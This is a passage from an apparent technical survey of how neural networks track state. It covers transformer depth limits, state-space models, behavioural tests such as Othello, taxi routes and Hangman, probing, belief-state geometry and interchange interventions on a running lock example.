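Mozer and colleagues' argument concerns a transformer that applies the updates in order. Information in a transformer moves upwards through the layers and forwards to later tokens, but never back down. The network needs the old state to compute the new one, so the new state must appear in a higher layer. If each update takes one layer, the state after the tenth event is in the tenth layer, and a network with 32 layers can make at most 32 updates. An associative scan also moves upwards, but it needs only one more round each time the record doubles in length. Running the same layers several times for each token allows more updates, but information still can't move back down.

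A transformer can also have trouble tracking state before it runs out of layers, because the early layers of later tokens cannot use a result computed in deep layers for an earlier token. Mozer and colleagues illustrate this with a conversation about Fred, who takes the day off work, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, first recommended footwear for a river bank. When the user asked whether Fred would find an ATM at this bank, it said this was highly likely.

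In experiments on another Google model, Gemma2-9B, Lepori and colleagues found that "bank" was still ambiguous in the shallow layers and became a river bank only in deeper ones. Mozer and colleagues illustrate the change as happening at the sixth layer. In that case, the first five layers of every later token lack the correct meaning and can link "bank" with "ATM" before the deeper layers can correct it. Mozer and colleagues add that newer models make this mistake much less often. The connections between layers have not changed, so there must be ways around the problem, and the argument is better evidence of a difficulty than of a fixed limit on performance.

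One way around this limit is to look back at earlier input. Mozer and colleagues give the example of the latch problem from the 1990s, in which a network must remember one bit from early in a sequence over a long gap. This was hard for the recurrent networks of the time but is trivial for a transformer, which can use attention to look the bit up. A transformer can also track separate things independently. If two people move around in a story, it can update each location separately, so one person's move does not push the other's location deeper into the layers.

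Retrieval is enough when some line of the record states the answer, but after a series of swaps no single line does. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) studied intermediate cases by training a small transformer, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, on Python sessions in which commands rearranged five variables and print statements revealed part of the result. Accuracy fell rapidly as they spaced the print statements further apart, from after every command to after every fourth. When each command could rearrange all five variables at once, the model failed unless a print statement followed every command.

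This fits the idea that transformers rely on retrieval where they can. However, the model also learned from the print statements during training, so removing them made the task harder to learn as well as harder to compute.

### State-space models

Merrill and colleagues proved that S4 and Mamba, two well-known state-space models, are also confined to TC⁰ when the number of layers is fixed. Under the same assumption as before, they too cannot track five objects at every sequence length, even though they pass a hidden state from each token to the next within the same layer.

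The reason lies in the matrix Aₜ that carries the old state forward. In S4, this matrix is the same at every step. In Mamba, it depends on the input but is diagonal, which means that it multiplies each number in the state by a factor and never moves a number to another place. For a state of two numbers, compare

diagonal: (x, y) → (ax, by)  and  swap: (x, y) → (y, x)

The order of multiplication matters for swaps but not for diagonal matrices. Many diagonal steps combine into one product of numbers for each diagonal entry, and the steps of the S4 model combine into a power of a single matrix. A circuit of fixed depth can compute either result without working through the steps one at a time.

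The limit disappears if each input can determine a full matrix. A swap can then have its own matrix, and a single layer can track any machine with a finite number of states. Since matrix multiplication is associative, a scan can still process the sequence in parallel. Applying a nonlinear function at every update also removes the limit, but this produces an ordinary recurrent network, which is harder to run in parallel.

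Merrill and colleagues tested both solutions on three problems, each with 60 possible states. With either solution, a single layer learned all three problems at every length they tried. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences on the two problems in which order matters. S4 and Mamba often needed fewer layers than the transformers and never needed more, so their recurrent design gave them some advantage in practice.

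An extended version of DeltaNet, a design from 2021, gets the same benefit from a more restricted matrix,

A = I − βkkᵀ

where I is the matrix that leaves the state unchanged, k is a vector of length 1, and β is a number that the network computes from the input. The original version keeps β between 0 and 1, so the most it can do is erase the part of the state that lies along k. Extending the range to 2 lets it reverse that part. With β = 2 and k = (1, −1)/√2, the matrix swaps two numbers exactly.

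Siems and colleagues trained both versions of DeltaNet and a transformer, each with 280 million parameters, on the Python sessions. Only the extended version reliably learned to track the variables, and it kept working on sessions longer than those it was trained on. One of its components consistently set β near 2. Restricting that component's range damaged the tracking, while restricting any other component's range made no difference. The network therefore seemed to rely on the operation that the theory requires.

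The extended version still has trouble when the events are uncertain. Suppose a program swaps two variables with probability one half and then prints one of them. The correct update rules out the arrangements that do not match the output, then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Rescaling is not linear. Without it, the number for the true arrangement halves each round and is below one millionth after 20 rounds.

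### Writing down intermediate steps

Transformers can get past the limit of a single pass by writing down the state as they go. When a model writes "beta.log is now locked", the result of its deepest layers becomes tokens that later passes read from the first layer up. A transformer that writes the arrangement of the balls after every swap has to make only one update at a time, so it can follow as many swaps as fit in its context.

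A few written steps would not be enough. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer stays within TC⁰ if the number of steps grows only with log n. Tracking 1,024 events by scan takes ten rounds of layers, whereas the simplest written method takes 1,024 notes. A model that can handle 64 events in a pass could combine the two methods by writing the arrangement once every 64 events, which would take only 16 notes.

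Mozer and colleagues accept that writing out intermediate steps extends what a transformer can compute, but they regard it as a wasteful workaround for ordinary state tracking. They note that a person does not have to keep repeating how two characters in a book are related. They would prefer recurrent networks that update such facts internally. Such networks would be harder to monitor, because they would do more of the calculation without steps that people can read.

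### What training finds

Mozer and colleagues point out that the result on log-depth transformers proves that some set of weights solves the problem, but does not show that training will find those weights. Experimental results are mixed. Merrill and Sabharwal's trained networks needed 4.8 layers per doubling of sequence length, close to the four in the theoretical construction, and *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* reports that some trained transformers learn a scan. But Merrill and Sabharwal used 100 million training sequences with the correct arrangement marked after every event. Siems and colleagues' transformer had to learn from print statements instead, and it did not learn to track the variables at all.

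Transformers can also struggle with problems that are in TC⁰. One of the two order-dependent problems that Merrill and colleagues tested is in TC⁰, so circuits of fixed depth can solve it at any length, but the transformers still needed more layers as the sequences grew. Transformers may be able to solve only some of the problems in TC⁰, or a solution may exist that training has difficulty finding. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

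An observer also learns little about a particular model from the theorems. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, every transformer with a fixed number of layers fails on some sequence of swaps, but the result does not identify the sequence or its length. On shorter sequences, a network with a given number of layers might have learned either a scan that is always right or a shortcut that is right on most of its training sequences.

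## Behavioural tests for a compressed state

The simplest way to find out what a trained network has learned is to look only at its outputs. An observer can give it two histories that lead to the same state and compare its outputs after each.

### Defining states by what can follow

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, proved in the 1950s, defines states without reference to a machine's internals. Two histories are equivalent if the same continuations are possible after both. The smallest machine that can do the task has exactly one state for each set of equivalent histories. For any two of its states, there must therefore be a continuation that is possible after one but not the other.

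Suppose a door opens only when its lock is unlocked. A lock that started locked and was toggled three times is equivalent to an untouched lock that started unlocked. "Open the door" is possible after both histories, "toggle, then open" is possible after neither, and any longer sequence of actions is likewise possible after both or neither. A lock that started locked and was toggled twice is locked, so a single attempt to open the door distinguishes it from the other two.

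Often the difference takes much longer to appear. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. The state is the number of discs in each column. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but if each column can hold 1,000 discs, its next move is legal in more than 99% of states. A test that checks only the next move would therefore give a near-perfect score to a program that tracks no state.

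Vafa and colleagues turned the theorem into scores that also cover longer continuations. For the compression score, they chose two histories that lead to the same state, sampled 30 continuations from the model after one history, and checked whether the model would also accept them after the other. They counted a continuation as accepted if the model gave every token in it a probability above 1%. The pair failed if the model rejected even one continuation.

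The distinction scores use histories that lead to different states. Recall is the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct. A model needs to do well on both compression and distinction, since one that treated every history alike would score perfectly on compression.

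### Taxi routes and Othello

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi routes through Manhattan. Each sequence gave a starting point and a destination, followed by turns such as "N" or "NE". The state was the current intersection and the destination, so the map's 4,580 intersections gave about 21 million states. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with distances altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

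All three did very well on ordinary tests. Their preferred next turn was legal almost every time, and between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route in 97% of new cases. The new scores were much lower. Vafa and colleagues also scored two existing transformers that predict moves in Othello, a board game on an 8 × 8 grid:

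| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi routes with imitated traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks through Manhattan | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Championship Othello games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic Othello games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The compression score is strict. If each of the 30 continuations has 30 turns, a disagreement at one turn in 1,000 is enough to fail about 59% of pairs. A score of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean the model confuses half the intersections. When Vafa and colleagues looked only one turn ahead, the model trained on random walks scored 1.00.

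Random slips alone do not explain the model's mistakes, however. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map that its routes implied, and found streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When they instead took correct routes and added random errors at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

They also tested the models by sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with a random legal one. When 1% of turns were replaced, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%. It fell to 8% when 10% were replaced, and to zero at 50%. These detours would not affect a system that used only the current intersection and the destination. The shortest-route model's training data contained no routes with detours, and the model seems to have depended on the route taken so far as well as the current intersection.

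The model trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced, and 74% when three quarters were. Its compression score was only 0.50, so a model can fail many compression tests and still be robust in use. In Othello, when 10% of moves were replaced at random, the model trained on championship games completed 5% of games legally, compared with 97% for the model trained on synthetic games. Both Othello models are transformers, so architecture alone does not determine whether a model passes.

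Vafa and colleagues also gave language models logic puzzles about three people in three seats. Here the state was the set of seating plans that the clues so far allowed. GPT-4, from 2023, solved every puzzle whose clues left only one possible seating, but its compression score was 0.21. In one case it accepted a further clue after one set of clues but rejected it after another set that allowed the same seatings. This is direct evidence that the wording of the earlier clues affected its answer.

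These models are old or small, and later work has improved on the taxi results by changing the training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a transformer to predict its own next internal representation as well as the next token, and reported a compression score of 0.71. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that compression also improved when a model learned to predict several tokens ahead. This fits the Connect-4 example, where training a model to predict only the next move does less to make it separate states that differ later. Some of the earlier failure was therefore probably due to the training objective rather than a limit of transformers.

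### Whether a model reuses its state

A model might track a state for the task it was trained on without being able to use it for other tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving each state of a small world a random label, 0 or 1. They trained an existing model further on a few labelled histories and checked how it labelled the rest. If the model generalises by state, it should give the same label to histories that end in the same state. They repeated the test with many random labellings, and a model that generalises by state should sometimes give different labels to histories that end in different states.

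One of these worlds was a line of five positions on which an agent could move left, move right or stay. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same state alike and 0.68 for telling different states apart. On the same two tests, an LSTM, a recurrent network from the 1990s, scored 0.78 and 0.92, and the state space model Mamba scored 0.57 and 0.87. On Othello, the transformer scored slightly higher than the LSTM on the second test (0.62 against 0.61) and clearly higher on the first (0.70 against 0.56).

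Before this extra training, every model's preferred next move on the line was legal. This was weak evidence of tracking, because a model could always choose to stay put, which is legal everywhere.

The models tended to merge states that allowed the same next moves. On the line, for example, the three middle positions all allow a move in either direction. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to write out the Othello board, it often got the board wrong but still produced one with the correct legal moves. A summary that keeps only the legal next moves compresses the history but is not sufficient, because boards with the same legal moves now can have different ones later.

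A transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits showed a similar gap. It predicted positions almost perfectly, but when it was then trained further to predict the force on each planet, its answers implied a different and nonsensical law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems. Newton's law gives the force from the masses and positions, so a model that generalised from these quantities should have found the same law for every sample.

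However, the extra training changes the weights, so the test measures how a model learns a new task and is weaker evidence about what the model computed before that training. Even a network that tracks the agent's position correctly could learn the new labels more easily from some other feature of the history.

### Learning each length separately

The amount of data a model needs is another clue to how it computes. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) used more than 200,000 training runs to search for the smallest training set from which a network could learn a state-tracking task. Most of the tasks were sums that wrap around. When adding modulo 5, for instance, a total of 5 becomes 0 and 6 becomes 1, so the running total has only five possible values. The inputs 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 give the running totals 2, 3, 3, 1, 0.

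The experiments compared a six-layer transformer with single-layer recurrent networks. When the models had to give the running total after each number in sequences of up to 20, the LSTM needed 80 examples and the transformer about 2 million. When trained only on the final answer, the LSTM learned parity at these lengths from 64 examples, and the transformer did not learn it even with the largest training set.

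The recurrent networks' advantage depends on the form of the task. The transformer did better when it could write out all the running totals after reading the whole input, needing about 1,700 examples for addition modulo 5, compared with about 68,000 for the LSTM. The transformer could look back at its own earlier totals, while the LSTM had to produce the whole list from its hidden state.

The transformer had particular trouble with mixed lengths. When it had to give the running total after each input, it could learn sequences of exactly 20 numbers from 9,200 examples. Learning all lengths up to 20 took the 2 million. Ebrahimi and colleagues measure this with a sharing factor,

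κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint

where Nₙ is the number of examples needed to learn length n alone and N_joint is the number needed to learn every length from 2 to L together. If one length helps with the others, κ is well above 1. If the network learns each length separately, it is about 1, and if the lengths interfere with each other, it is below 1.

On addition modulo 5 with lengths up to 10, the transformer's factor was about 1 or lower in every format. It was 0.28 when the transformer wrote its running totals after the input, so learning the lengths together took about 3.6 times as many examples as learning them separately. The recurrent networks had factors well above 1 when they gave either a total after each input or only the final answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues found the same pattern for rearrangements of five objects.

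A stateful system makes the same kind of update at every step, so what it learns from examples of one length should carry over to other lengths. To add the eighth number, it needs only that number and the total so far, just as it would to add the seventy-first. A network that instead works out the answer from the whole record uses the number of entries and their positions in its calculation, so it may learn different ways to combine seven entries and eight. This is trace dependence, because the network's behaviour depends on a feature of the record that doesn't affect the correct next step.

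The networks' performance on longer sequences supports this explanation. At twice the longest training length, the transformer's accuracy was no better than chance in any format. The LSTM remained almost perfectly accurate if it was trained on mixed lengths with a total after each input.

Low sharing is not conclusive evidence of trace dependence. The recurrent networks' sharing factor also fell to about 1 when they had to list all the totals after reading the input, even though they had only their hidden state to work from. Ebrahimi and colleagues think limited memory was the likely cause. High sharing would not prove that a network kept a running state either, since Merrill and Sabharwal's pairwise construction uses the same weights at every length. The tested networks were also small and trained from scratch on one task, and a large language model may have learned more general methods.

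### Games with a hidden number

In the game of "higher" and "lower", the player who answers is supposed to hold a state that never appears in the conversation. Mozer and colleagues reported that Gemini 3 (Fast) gave contradictory answers, which shows that it had not kept to a number or even to a range. Consistent answers would have been harder to interpret, because the model could have produced them either by holding a number or by rereading its earlier answers.

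An observer can separate these possibilities by copying the conversation and continuing each copy differently. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) did this for two tasks in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. In Hangman, the model chooses a secret word and tells the player which guessed letters it contains. In the other, it plays a patient with a hidden illness for a medical student practising diagnosis. After four turns, they asked one copy to reveal the secret. They asked each of the other copies about one of five candidates that fitted the conversation so far, including the revealed secret. To pass, the model had to confirm the revealed secret and reject the other four candidates.

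They tested four open models with 20 to 235 billion parameters, and discarded the models' private reasoning after each turn, as ordinary chat systems do. Each model played each task 50 times, and pass rates ranged from 2% to 26%. Some models confirmed several incompatible secrets, and others rejected every candidate, including the one they had revealed. A student practising with a patient played by one of these models might not notice that the patient had no fixed illness.

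Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a model in this position can't do the task in general. Suppose the visible pattern is "_a_e", which fits both "cake" and "game", and the player guesses "k". The correct reply depends on the secret word, but the model's input is the same for both words, so any given reply must be equally likely whichever word is the secret. A transformer's cached activations don't help, because they depend only on that input.

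The proof assumes that the same conversation could have occurred with either secret. A model that always chose "cake" could play consistently from the public record, as could one that derived a word from the opening message by a fixed rule. The theorem therefore rules out playing Hangman only when the model chooses its word freely and the choice leaves no trace in the text.

When Baldelli and colleagues let the models keep their private reasoning, the pass rate in Hangman rose to between 82% and 98%. A private note that the model rewrote each turn, usually under 100 tokens long, worked about as well, with pass rates from 76% to 100%. In Hangman at least, the models could use a state well enough once they had somewhere to keep it. Results for the diagnosis task were more mixed, with pass rates from 18% to 96% using the same kind of note.

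In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), Luo, Xu and colleagues used a similar game in which a model secretly picks one of ten numbers and answers yes-or-no questions. After each turn, they asked the model in a separate copy of the conversation which number it had picked. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, changed its answer at 43% of turns on average and at least once in every game. Yet a second model that checked its public replies found no contradictions in them. GPT-4o may have kept to the numbers that were still possible and picked one whenever it was asked. Knowing which numbers were still possible would be enough to play the public game, but not to predict which one GPT-4o would reveal.

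### State tracking in code

Siems and colleagues used Python sessions with partial printouts, which let an observer control how much of the state the record contains. A full printout would have made every earlier command irrelevant, since all histories that end with the same full arrangement are equivalent.

The networks trained on sessions of up to 64 commands, with print statements at most eight commands apart. The test sessions had 128 commands, with print statements 16 commands apart. The extended DeltaNet's success on these longer sessions and gaps is good evidence that it learned a reusable update rule. The transformer's failure is less informative about how it computes, because it had not learned the task on shorter sessions either.

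Behavioural tests also have trouble with real programs, which may branch on a random number or on the reply from an outside service that the model cannot see, so that the record leaves several states possible. Two histories can then allow the same continuations but with different probabilities. The Myhill–Nerode test would count these histories as equivalent, even though a good summary should keep them apart, so an observer would have to compare probabilities as well.

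### Passing without a state

A trace-based system that replayed the record correctly every time would get perfect compression and distinction scores, so comparing outputs could not tell it apart from a stateful one. Testing whether a network treats equivalent histories alike can show how predictable it is on those histories, but not how it produces its outputs.

The tests also cover only some histories and continuations. As with the list of four sentences that matches a grammar, a system can agree with a state machine on every tested case without following its rules. A network that counted toggles would handle a lock perfectly until the count grew too large for it. More tests make a coincidence less likely, especially if they include longer sequences and unusual routes, but they can't cover every length. The Othello model trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 on compression, yet Vafa and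 colleagues cite a separate analysis of a transformer trained on Othello that found local rules of thumb inside it and no coherent model of the board.

Low accuracy also needs a baseline for comparison. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, models had to say whether one person stood to the left or right of another after a series of swaps among three people. The paper included a "stateless" baseline that ignores every swap and answers from the starting position. After ten swaps, Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, was right 52% of the time without written reasoning, the same as the baseline. GPT-4o was right at least 96% of the time after any number of swaps from one to ten, which rules out the baseline's method, but it could still have been replaying the swaps correctly.

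A network that fails these tests may still have a state. In the taxi experiment, a probe could read the current intersection from the activations of all three models more than 90% of the time, even though their compression scores were 0.50 or lower. The models may have represented the intersection without using it consistently. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), which returns to the taxi models, argues that neither successful behaviour nor an accurate internal representation is enough on its own to show how a transformer models its world.

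## Reading a state from activations and testing whether it is used

The probes on the taxi models showed that the activations encoded the current intersection, but not whether the models used it. To find that out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether this affects the models' outputs.

### Training and scoring a probe

To build a probe for the lock, a researcher runs a network on thousands of histories and saves its activations at one layer and one token, such as the last token of each history. A program replays the events to compute the correct label, "locked" or "unlocked". The researcher then trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations, leaving the network unchanged, and tests the classifier on held-out histories.

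A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each label and picks the label with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, which can combine the activations in more complicated ways. When the target is a number, researchers usually fit a regression and report R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for.

These scores are hard to interpret by themselves. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each one with a floor, which is the score that a chosen set of simple inputs already allows, and a ceiling, which is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and the probe recovers the fraction

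U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one of Garg's experiments, the probe's R² for a quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed, because the data had become less informative. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so the network was still extracting about the same share of what was available.

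### Why a high score is not enough

A flexible probe may compute the state itself instead of reading it from the activations. If the activations preserve a list of the toggles, the probe can learn to count them, so its success is weak evidence that the network did. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks to detect this problem. The researcher replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones, for instance by flipping a coin for each file name and using the result wherever that name occurs. These labels are unrelated to anything the network learned, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. A probe that does well on the real labels and badly on the arbitrary ones provides better evidence about the network.

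Even a network with random weights preserves some information about its input, so researchers often train the same probe on such a network and compare the scores.

Neither precaution rules out information that is present but unused. Suppose a tiny network has two activations, each +1 when the lock is unlocked and −1 when it is locked, and only the first affects the output. A probe on the second activation would be right every time, but changing that activation would not change the output. This can happen in many places in a large network, because a fact may be a by-product of another calculation or useful only for a different task.

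### Boards inside Othello models

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves in Othello. Placing a disc flips any opposing discs caught in a line between it and another of the player's discs, so one move can change many squares. The network was given only lists of moves, such as "A4", without the board or the rules. After training on 20 million synthetic games, its top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues also left games that began with one of the four opening moves out of the training data, then tested the network on those games. The rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

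They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, while the best nonlinear probe was wrong 1.7% of the time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the nonlinear probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on an untrained network, which is evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out. Training might have made the list of moves easier for a probe to process without causing the network to compute the board.

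Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that a linear probe can read the board state from Othello-GPT's activations if the discs are labelled differently. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, so they labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe was right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with 75% for black and white. A disc's colour depends on both whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot combine the two facts to recover the colour.

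For Garg's measure, the floor can be the accuracy of guessing the most common content of each square at each point in the game, which is 61.8%. The ceiling is 100%, because the moves determine the board. The linear probe therefore closes about 35% of the gap between them for colours and 99% for "mine" and "yours". The low score for colours came from the researchers' choice of variable, so a failed probe is also only weak evidence that a network lacks a state.

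Both teams tested whether the network used the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed as errors. The adjustment reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could reach. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, which reduced the average from 2.72 errors to 0.10.

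This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT compresses the moves into a board and uses it to predict the next move. But the network seems to rebuild the board from the trace of past moves for each prediction, rather than carry it from one move to the next. Nanda and colleagues found that attention in the first layer gathers the squares already played from the list of moves, which is enough to work out which squares are empty. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeded even on a one-layer Othello transformer, which has too few layers to update a board move by move.

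Othello-GPT also seems to have ways of finding legal moves that don't depend on the complete board. From about the middle of the game, it often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where it had the whole board right. Editing its internal board late in the game still changed its predictions, so it probably combines the board with simpler methods, such as checking which of the few remaining empty squares have discs next to them.

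### Many local rules

A network could represent the board accurately without having a general rule for updating it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that Lin and colleagues found a year earlier. If A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule applies only to these squares, and it is unreliable even there because it does not depend on who owns the discs on B4 and C4. Other parts of the network have to correct its mistakes.

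Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. They tried to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In one later layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They then switched off the neurons that responded to one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the same move legal. This suggests that the neurons do roughly what the trees predict, but that the network could usually identify the move without them.

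*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, also learned the layout of the board, so this result is not unique to Othello-GPT. An observer who can read Othello-GPT's board state can predict many of its next moves, but not how well it will maintain the board. If separate rules handle each diagonal, success on one is weak evidence of success on the others.

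### Belief states

The moves in Othello determine the board, but an agent often has to act without being sure of the state. The belief state is then a set of probabilities, one for each possible state. Researchers study belief states with hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step.

For example, suppose a machine repeats a cycle of three tokens: a 0, a 1 and a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An observer who starts at an unknown point gives each position in the cycle a probability of 1/3. If the first token is 0, it was either the fixed 0 (1/3) or a random digit that came up 0 (1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6). The fixed 1 therefore comes next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the second token is 1, only the first explanation survives, and the random digit must come next. In general, after a token x the belief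 η becomes

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state, and dividing by ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1** makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Before any tokens, the next one is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After "01", the next token is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one following it is certain to be 0. A network that kept only its prediction for the next token would lose this difference, just as a list of legal next moves omits differences between Othello boards.

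In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on the output of a machine with three hidden states. A belief about the machine's current state, given its output so far, is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For this machine, the possible beliefs form a fractal. A linear regression from the network's 64 activations reproduced the fractal, including on held-out data. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the output histories, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the regression itself did not produce the fractal.

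Their second machine emits two random bits and then a bit that shows whether the two differ. An observer of this machine can have 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95), and matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The researchers found this pattern only when they combined the activations of all layers, not in any single layer.

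Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the network uses these beliefs for updating. They also mention a network, built by hand to predict the second machine perfectly, in which a linear probe cannot read the beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that recurrent networks contain the same geometry as transformers. We therefore cannot tell from the geometry whether a network updated its belief token by token or worked it out from the whole record.

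*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the finding to six open language models that had not been trained for the task. Each prompt contained 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers then replaced the beliefs at the last ten positions. Doing this in the final third of the layers moved the models' predictions towards those that fit the inserted belief, while inserting a random belief did not. After edits in early layers, later layers tended to restore the original prediction.

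The models may not have fully used this information. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions were typically about as accurate as those of a program that uses only the last three to five letters, although its activations usually contained enough information to do better. Balcells and colleagues also leave open whether the part of a belief that does not affect the next token influences later predictions. A belief needs that part to be a sufficient state, so the interventions do not yet show that the models use a sufficient state to make predictions.

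Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, found that small transformers can keep beliefs about different things separate. They trained networks on the joint behaviour of two simulated agents that responded to each other, and each agent had its own set of directions in the activations. Replacing the belief about one agent closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original prediction and the correct prediction for the new belief. The method did not work for every process they tried. Separate beliefs also need fewer numbers than a joint belief, for example four instead of 2⁴ − 1 = 15 for four independent two-state locks.

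### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

The Othello experiments edited activations with the help of a probe. An interchange intervention copies them from another run:

1. Run the network on a source input and save its activations.
2. Choose the activations that might hold the variable of interest, such as the condition of the lock.
3. Run the network on a base input, but replace its chosen activations with those from the source run.
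4. Let the network finish, and compare its output with the prediction.

The prediction comes from an algorithm that the researcher thinks the network follows. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out a theory of when such an algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. The researcher matches each variable in the algorithm with a set of activations and gives a rule for translating the activations into values of the variable. The algorithm is a fair description if

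translation of (network after a swap) = algorithm after the matching change

for every swap. Few descriptions of real networks are perfect, so researchers report the share of swaps that the algorithm predicts correctly, which they call interchange intervention accuracy.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small example that matches the pairwise calculation for the lock. The inputs x₁ to x₄ can stand for four events, marked 1 or 0 as before. The algorithm checks whether the first two inputs are equal, does the same for the last two, and then checks whether the two results agree. Two equal events leave the lock unchanged. In the network, two units hold the result for the first pair:

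max(0, x₁ − x₂)  and  max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Both are 0 if the events are equal, and one of them is 1 otherwise.

In one example, the base input is 1, 1, 1, 0, which changes the lock, and the source input is 1, 0, 1, 0. Copying the two units' values from the source run into the base run replaces (0, 0) with (1, 0), so the first pair now counts as a change. The second pair is also a change, and two changes cancel. If the network uses the pairwise algorithm, the output should therefore switch to "unchanged", and it does. An algorithm that goes through the events in order would give the same answers on all 16 possible inputs, so no behavioural test could distinguish the two. Swaps can, because the sequential algorithm would also need a variable for the net change after three events, and this network has no units that hold that value.

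### The decisive test on the lock

Take three histories of beta.log:

- **A:** the file starts locked, and a job toggles it three times. It is now unlocked.
- **B:** the file starts unlocked, and a job toggles it once. It is now locked.
- **C:** the file starts unlocked, and nothing touches it. It is still unlocked.

A researcher runs the network on history A and replaces the candidate activations at the last token with those from B or C. The text of A and the cached activations for its earlier tokens stay in the context. The researcher then asks whether the file is locked, either immediately or after one more toggle. Without a swap, the correct answer is "unlocked" immediately and "locked" after the toggle.

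Histories A and B have different text and different states. A and C have different text but the same state. Four kinds of computation predict four different patterns of answers:

| How the network works | B moved in | B moved in, then one toggle | C moved in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the lock's condition forward | locked | unlocked | unlocked |
| Rebuilds the condition from the record after each event | locked | locked | unlocked |
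| Searches the record only when asked | unlocked | locked | unlocked |
| Carries the number of toggles and looks up the starting condition | unlocked | locked | locked |

Only the first network is stateful in the full sense, because it applies the next toggle to the inserted condition. A network that rebuilds the condition gives the same answer at first, but it goes back to A's record when the next event arrives, as Othello-GPT seems to do with its board. The swap has no effect on a network that searches the record when asked.

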